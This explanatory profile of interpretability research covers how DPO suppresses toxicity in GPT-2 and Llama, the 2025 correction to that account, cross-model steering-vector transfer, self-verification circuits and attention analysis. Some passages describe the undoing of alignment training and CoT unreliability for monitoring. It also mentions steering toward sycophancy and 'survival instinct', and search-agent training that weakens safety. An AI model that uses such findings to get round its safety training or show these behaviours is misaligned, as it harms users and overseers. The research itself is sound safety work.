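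After preference training, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The original model completed "You are such a piece of" with an expletive, but afterward it wrote "work. I have been a fan of your work".

Lee and colleagues found that preference training left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. All of the model's parameters, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their originals. However, the toxic neurons activated less because the residual stream now matched their keys less well.

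Suppose that x · k for one toxic neuron is 2 before training. GELU turns this into about 1.95, so the neuron adds about 1.95 times its value vector to the stream. Suppose that after training the same prompt gives −0.5. GELU turns that into about −0.15, so the neuron now subtracts a little of that toxic vector. The neuron's weights are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from its input.

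Lee and colleagues call the set of inputs that activate a neuron its activation region. In their account, DPO teaches GPT-2 an offset, a fairly consistent shift that moves the stream out of the toxic neurons' regions. Weights that hardly changed can produce a drop of 2.5 because a great many of them contribute. The 19 layers before layer 19 (the numbering starts at zero) contain 77,824 MLP neurons. If those neurons contributed equally, each would lower the match by only about 0.00003.

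The researchers traced the offset to earlier value vectors and found that most of these had moved in the opposite direction to the stream. This happens because most neurons are inactive on any given token, and with GELU an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation. If a value vector changes by −d and its activation is −0.1, the stream changes by +0.1d.

The evidence for the offset comes mostly from comparing directions and activations before and after training. Lee and colleagues didn't test how far toxicity would fall if they added only the offset to the original model, and the later correction concerns this missing test.

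They suspected the changes were small and widely spread because preference training penalises drift from the original model. They contrasted this with a 2023 study by Samyak Jain and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning, without such a penalty, produced localised "wrappers" in the late layers. The comparison is only suggestive, since Jain's team also used different tasks.

### The Llama 2 results and the proposals

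The preprint of January 2024 covered only GPT-2. For the ICML version, Lee and colleagues added Llama2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and DPO lowered its toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. The quality of its text also fell somewhat. The overlap between its continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real text dropped from 0.227 to 0.194, whereas in GPT-2 it had stayed level.

Llama 2 scales each value vector by the product of two numbers, both computed from the residual stream. One acts as a gate, and a gate value near zero blocks the other number. After DPO, both numbers were lower for the most toxic vectors. The toxic vectors had again barely changed, but the researchers did not find the pattern of earlier value vectors that had produced the offset in GPT-2. Both models therefore support the general claim that DPO leaves toxic vectors in place and activates them less, but the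 detailed account of how it does so applies only to GPT-2.

Lee and colleagues also restored toxic behaviour in both trained models, fully in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2, which supports their claim that training had not removed the capability.

Lee and colleagues suggested several ideas for making alignment training more robust, but the paper tests none of them. Developers might remove the regions that produce unwanted text instead of bypassing them, or update only the weights responsible for it. They might also add layers that suppress unwanted behaviour, or restrict training to late layers. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues had also asked whether updating only the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, could reproduce the offset. They also wanted a measure of how easily a model's training could be undone, one that did not rely on test prompts.

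### The 2025 correction

In 2024 Yushi Yang, Filip Sondej, Harry Mayne and Adam Mahdi found that quieting a few toxic neurons in the original model did not produce most of DPO's benefit, as it should if DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons. Lee was not an author of their workshop papers. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to dampened toxic neurons, and a second version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), attributed 4.9%. Both figures measure toxicity by change along a probe's direction, not by the text that the model writes.

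Lee joined them for the full study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), and so co-wrote the correction to his own paper. The study appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another to measure what they contribute. The researchers recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO-trained model over the 1,199 toxic prompts, then fixed chosen neurons in the original model at those averages and generated text with it.

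They first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. (The scores differ from those of 2024 because the researchers used another scoring tool, Detoxify.) The toxic neurons' share of the effect is therefore

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%.

GPT-2 was the most favourable case for the 2024 account.

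| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons patched | DPO | Share explained | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

The 256 neurons are only 0.26% of those in GPT-2's MLP layers, so their effect is far larger than their number suggests. But most of the total effect comes from elsewhere, and in Llama and Gemma nearly all of it does. Under a stricter definition, which counted a neuron as toxic only if its ten most promoted tokens included a toxic one, each model had between 3 and 59 toxic neurons, and these explained even less of the effect.

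### Four groups of neurons

The last column of the table refers to four groups of neurons that Yang and colleagues defined to account for the rest. A neuron's contribution along the toxic direction is its activation multiplied by its value vector's alignment with that direction. The groups are the four combinations of positive ("toxic") or negative ("anti-toxic") alignment with positive or negative activation before training.

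| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change with DPO | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls further | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises towards zero | Adds less toxicity |

Neurons in the last row reduce toxicity when their activations rise. For example, a neuron with an alignment of −0.5 adds 0.05 to the toxic direction when its activation is −0.10, but only 0.03 when its activation rises to −0.06. In GPT-2, where about 87% of neurons have negative activations, this group makes up 51% of the neurons that reduce toxicity. The 2024 paper considered only the group in the first row, which makes up 7%.

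Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Patching can outperform DPO because it copies only the helpful changes from DPO training, which made 52% to 58% of neurons contribute less to toxicity and the rest contribute more. Patching also reduced the overlap with real Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, the overlap fell from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO did not reduce it.

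The four groups largely follow from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. They first chose those whose toxic contribution had fallen, and any such neuron must belong to one of the four groups, except in the rare case of a zero value. If its weights barely changed, the direction in which its activation moved also follows from that selection. Across all neurons, they found practically no correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the changes as largely random. The total increases and decreases in toxic contribution are both large and nearly cancel, leaving a small net reduction.

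A further experiment is a better test because it did not use the trained model's activations. The researchers took roughly the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe within each group and shifted each activation by 1%, downwards for toxic value vectors and upwards for anti-toxic ones. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, again with some loss of overlap with real text. A version without a probe also worked, using as its toxic direction the difference between the average vectors of five swear words and of five words such as "thanks" and "peace". Tiny shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to suppress toxic text, but it is harder to establish whether DPO reduces toxicity in exactly this way.

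Using a single probe is another limitation. When Yang and colleagues used three toxic directions at once in GPT-2, roughly for curses, insults and sexual terms, about 75% of value vectors were toxic along at least one and anti-toxic along another. The four groups therefore depend on treating toxicity as a single direction.

### What survives, and why the training is fragile

Several findings from 2024 held up. In all four models, the value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, many small changes together reduced toxicity, and toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues had already found that the offset came from thousands of earlier neurons, but they thought it mattered because it switched off a few toxic neurons further on. The patching results show that switching off these neurons accounts for only a small part of the effect in most models, so the widespread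 changes must reduce toxicity mainly in other ways.

The correction also changed Lee's published explanation of why alignment training is fragile. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that the vectors behind toxic text are "still sitting in the model, but simply not triggered". This suggests that the problem lies in a few identifiable places, which makes the proposal to remove or retrain the responsible weights look promising. The 2025 paper describes harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" across the whole network, so that small disruptions almost anywhere might expose them. If so, removing a few hundred toxic neurons would help much less.

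Yang and colleagues suggest that this shallowness may be unavoidable if a model is to keep its general language ability, because the penalty on drift leads to small changes everywhere rather than large changes in a few places. That is a plausible extension of the 2024 hypothesis, but neither study varied the strength of the penalty and measured how easily the training could be undone. Both studies also used one narrow kind of training, on synthetic pairs about toxicity, in models of at most eight billion parameters.

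## Postdoctoral work at Harvard since September 2024

Lee became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard in September 2024, with Wattenberg and Viégas as his hosts. Wattenberg had already co-written the Othello and toxicity papers with him. Wattenberg and Viégas lead Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab. Before they turned to machine learning, they built data visualisation tools, including the public platform Many Eyes at IBM. Much of Lee's work with them is about geometry, meaning how the vectors inside a model lie relative to one another.

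Lee's CV still listed the fellowship in April 2026. In 2024 he received a grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which funded research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI chose 50 of the 2,700 applicants. He was programme chair of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML in 2026.

### Moving a steering vector between models

A language model uses a vector for each token at both its input and its output. The input vector, called the embedding, starts the token's residual stream. The model uses the output vector, called the unembedding, to score the token as a possible next token. Some models use the same set of vectors for both, and others learn separate sets.

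Lee wrote *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) with Melanie Weber, also at Harvard, and his two hosts. They asked whether different models arrange their tokens in the same way. The paper won one of four outstanding paper awards at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which accepted 418 papers.

Researchers can compare two models by looking at the relations between tokens within each one. They can't compare the models' vectors directly, because a larger model's vectors usually contain more numbers and the individual numbers have no shared meaning. To measure global similarity, Lee and colleagues took the same 20,000 tokens in two models, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each model, and correlated the two sets of about 200 million similarities each. A high correlation means that tokens whose vectors point in similar directions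 in one model also do so in the other.

They made these comparisons within three families of models (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2), each with a shared vocabulary. Most correlations were high. A Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version correlated almost perfectly, so instruction tuning had hardly changed the arrangement. The paper does not explain two exceptions: the Gemma 2 models had low correlations, and in the Llama 3 models with two sets of vectors, only the unembeddings matched.

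Local similarity concerns a token and its nearest neighbours. The first measure describes each token's vector e as a weighted mix of its ten nearest neighbours n₁ to n₁₀, with weights chosen to minimise

‖e − (w₁n₁ + … + w₁₀n₁₀)‖², where w₁ + … + w₁₀ = 1.

Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole space does not change these weights, so they can be compared between models of different sizes. For example, if "Tuesday" is roughly half "Monday" and half "Wednesday" in one model, the same mix should also give "Tuesday" in the other if they share this structure. For most tokens, nearly the same mix worked in both models. Tokens whose weights showed no similarity may have hardly appeared in the training data, leaving their vectors close to their random starting values.

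The second measure is the number of dimensions a token's neighbourhood occupies. Lee and colleagues took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to explain 95% of their variance. In GPT-2 medium, the number "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, scored 508. "Police" scored 577, and the word fragment "oit", with a jumble of neighbours, scored 635. The same tokens tended to score high or low across the GPT-2 models and across the Llama 3 models, but again not in Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues take the scores as a sign that tokens lie on a lower-dimensional surface. That inference is doubtful, because random points scored 611 by the same method. The ranking of tokens is more informative than the scores, as Lee and colleagues also say.

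The practical result is a method called EMB2EMB. It transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. A steering vector from Llama 3's one-billion-parameter model has 2,048 numbers, while the residual stream of the eight-billion model has 4,096, so it does not even fit. EMB2EMB finds a translation between the two from their unembeddings:

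1. Take 100,000 tokens and look up each one's unembedding in the source model (u) and the target model (t).
2. Find the matrix A that makes Au as close as possible to t across all the tokens, by least squares.
3. Multiply the source model's steering vector v by A, and add αAv to the target model's residual stream, where α sets the strength.

The procedure does not use the middle layers, although steering takes place there. Lee and colleagues offer an intuition for why it still works. Layers only add to the residual stream, so part of a vector added early remains at the end, where the unembeddings turn it into words. The tokens nearest to a steering vector often fit its concept, and some of this match remained after the transfer. For example, one vector pushed a model towards "myopic" choices, such as a million dollars today over a billion in a year. When it was transferred from the eight-billion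 to the three-billion model, its opposite direction was still close to "Wait" and "waiting".

The main test used seven behaviours in Llama 3, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Lee and colleagues gave the model questions with two answers and measured how the probability of the answer showing the behaviour changed with α. In most cases, vectors from the smaller models affected the eight-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. They also subtracted transferred toxicity vectors in GPT-2 models, using the 1,199 prompts from the 2024 study, and most of these worked about as well as the target model's own. All the transfers were between models of the same family with a shared vocabulary. Lee and colleagues did not test steering in Gemma 2, where the geometry matched poorly.

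### How a model checks its own answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Several studies have found that these steps do not always reflect the computation behind the answer, so reading them may not be a reliable way to monitor a model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore studied a model's activations, focusing on how it recognises that it has found a correct solution. Lee and his hosts wrote the paper with Lihao Sun of the University of Chicago and Chris Wendler of Northeastern University.

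They chose a number puzzle called CountDown. Given 20, 14 and 40, for example, the model has to make 28, which it can do with 40 × 14 / 20. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on such puzzles with the recipe for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and the right format. This kind of training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which is usually a drawback. Here it helped the researchers know exactly where each verdict would appear, because the model came to write every attempt in the same way and end it with either "(this works)" or "(not 28)".

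They studied the mechanism from both ends. Starting from the output, they trained linear probes to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts just before the model wrote the opening bracket. The probes were usually over 90% accurate after the first few layers. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream could also change the model's verdict. In one example with a target of 46, the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" They report only a few such examples and no success rate.

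Lee and his coauthors then looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's directions, as in the toxicity study. Some promoted words such as "success" and "correctly", while others promoted words for failure, often in Chinese. Switching off the 50 closest "success" vectors in each layer of the model's second half made "this" less likely, but "this" usually remained the model's first choice. The vectors therefore contribute to the verdict but don't fully determine it.

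Starting from the input, Lee and colleagues reasoned that the model must compare its result with the target number in the prompt, and that only attention heads can fetch that number. They found that 33 of the 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had reached a correct answer. Almost all of these heads were in the first 22 layers, while the "success" neurons were mostly in later layers.

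To connect the two, they used the weights to estimate how strongly each head's output would activate the "success" neurons. They then switched the heads off one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, and found that switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough.

The test used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and recognised as solved. When either the 33 heads or just the three were switched off, the model almost always failed to accept its correct solutions and kept searching. Most of the "success" neurons also became far less active, which supports the proposed route from the heads, through the neurons, to the model's judgement of whether a puzzle is solved.

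The three heads are not the whole mechanism, and Lee and colleagues do not claim they are. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets that also disabled checking, including one of eight heads and one of 17. The estimate ignores interactions between heads and how the layers in between affect their output.

The results only partly carried over to other models. The original Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, could solve the puzzles when the prompt included five worked examples. Switching off the 33 heads disabled its checking too, at least temporarily, but switching off just the three heads had less effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

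They then tried a general reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and used EMB2EMB to transfer the probe. The probe led them to similar "success" and "failure" neurons. But this time 552 of the 1,920 heads met a lower threshold of 5% attention, and the smaller set they selected still had 351. Even then, the model mostly rejected a correct solution at first and then corrected itself, in words such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Its checking appears to be much more widely spread, or to have a backup. The study also covers only problems where the prompt contains the answer to check against. Checking a historical claim, for instance, requires knowledge stored in the model, and Lee and colleagues could only speculate that such checking uses similar representations.

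### Why a head attends to a token

The self-verification study identified attention heads by which tokens they attended to, but did not explain why they attended to those tokens. A head scores a token by the dot product of a query q and a key k, which is a single number. Two tokens might score high because they share a topic, a position or something else, and the score alone does not show which. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) introduced a way to separate these reasons. Lee wrote it with Viégas, Wattenberg and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion and Harvard's Kempner Institute.

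The method compares matching and non-matching pairs of queries and keys. In an invented example, each query and key contains two numbers, one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (+1 for round, −1 for square). To isolate colour, the method pairs each of many queries with two keys of the query's shape, one of the same colour and one of the other colour. It then multiplies each number in the query by each number in the key and averages the products over all the queries.

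| Product | Colours match | Colours differ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query colour × key colour | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Query shape × key shape | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query colour × key shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query shape × key colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shape contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels, and only colour is left. In a real head, no single number stands for colour, but the same subtraction works on the full table of products:

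ΔC = average(q kᵀ, matching) − average(q kᵀ, non-matching)

Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in query space and key space that account for ΔC. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature occupies. The method requires no training.

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task with two hidden features of known size. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both features. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. When the head was too small, it represented the features in overlapping dimensions (superposition), and the method got their sizes wrong.

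They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. One test used attention heads that pick out list items in a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up one dimension. Lee and colleagues swapped the five-dimensional category part of the keys between an item that fitted the request and one that did not. This moved far more attention to the wrong item than swapping five random dimensions did, but not all of the attention moved, so the heads also respond to something else.

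Another test used prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and then asked, for example, which box the jam was in. Earlier research had found that models can look up the answer by order (jam was in the second pair) or by the word itself. To isolate order, Lee and colleagues kept the question the same, shuffled the pairs, and compared the box in the matching position with the others. To isolate the word, they copied each prompt and replaced the jam with another object, such as a pen, both in its box and in the question. They then compared the jam's box in the original with the pen's box in the copy, so that only the word differed. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

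Because a score is a sum over the parts of the query, the method can also divide it:

score = order part + word part + unexplained part

In one example, the head relied more on the word than on the order, and parts of the score also went to two wrong boxes. Such mistakes are easy to miss in the final attention weights. One weakness of the division is that any overlap between the order and word directions counts towards whichever part the researchers remove first.

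The main limit is that researchers must decide in advance which feature to look for. A head may also divide features differently than people do. In the artificial task, Lee and colleagues had defined each hidden feature as one unit, but some heads split it into independent components. Finding the features without human guidance remains future work.

### Multiplication and in-context learning

Xiaoyan Bai and Itamar Pres, two of Lee's co-authors on the toxicity paper, led *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), with Lee as last author. They trained a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got under 1% of products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The model learned the digits at the ends of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones, which are harder. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on four products of digits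 and on a carry that involves six more. The same small model reached 100% when training began with the working written out and gradually removed it. Its first layer gathered pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier tokens, and its second layer retrieved what each answer digit needed. This model's representations of the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon, the odd digits on the other, and digits that differ by five at corresponding corners. Bai and colleagues also reached 99% without the written working, by training the model to predict the running sum for each column as well as the answer. The paper acknowledges that this fix is specific to multiplication.

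*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to need distant connections only because the numbers are written in a single line, and that on a two-dimensional grid a model with 321 parameters can multiply using only local steps. This does not explain why ordinary training fails when the numbers are in a line, which is how language models receive them.

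Lee also continued to study how models represent a world they know only through sequences. "ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations" (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published at the ICLR conference, examines a world defined only in the prompt. Core Francisco Park, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Yongyi Yang shared first authorship with Lee, and Hidenori Tanaka supervised. The team placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid, took a random walk across it, and gave Llama 3.1-8B the list of words visited. As the list grew, the activations for neighbouring words moved closer together until a plot of them resembled the grid. Soon afterwards, the model's predictions of valid next words began to improve rapidly, in a pattern that simple copying from the prompt could not explain. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order still dominated the activations,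 and the new ring appeared only in weaker components. Park had found the first ring-shaped representations. Lee suggested trying grids, connected the work to world models, and ran the interventions and most of the checks on other models. The paper compares the sudden change to percolation, in which scattered links abruptly join into one network, but calls the analogy loose because the graphs were small.

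Other researchers have since used the task, for example in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026). *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirmed that models form these representations but found that the models often cannot use them flexibly. A grid in the activations is therefore weaker evidence of a usable world model than it may seem.

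Lee and his co-authors on the DPO correction, Yushi Yang and Adam Mahdi of Oxford, also worked on *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) and a preprint with a similar title. They examined how training models to use a search engine can weaken the safety behaviour they learned earlier, including through attacks that lead them to make harmful searches.
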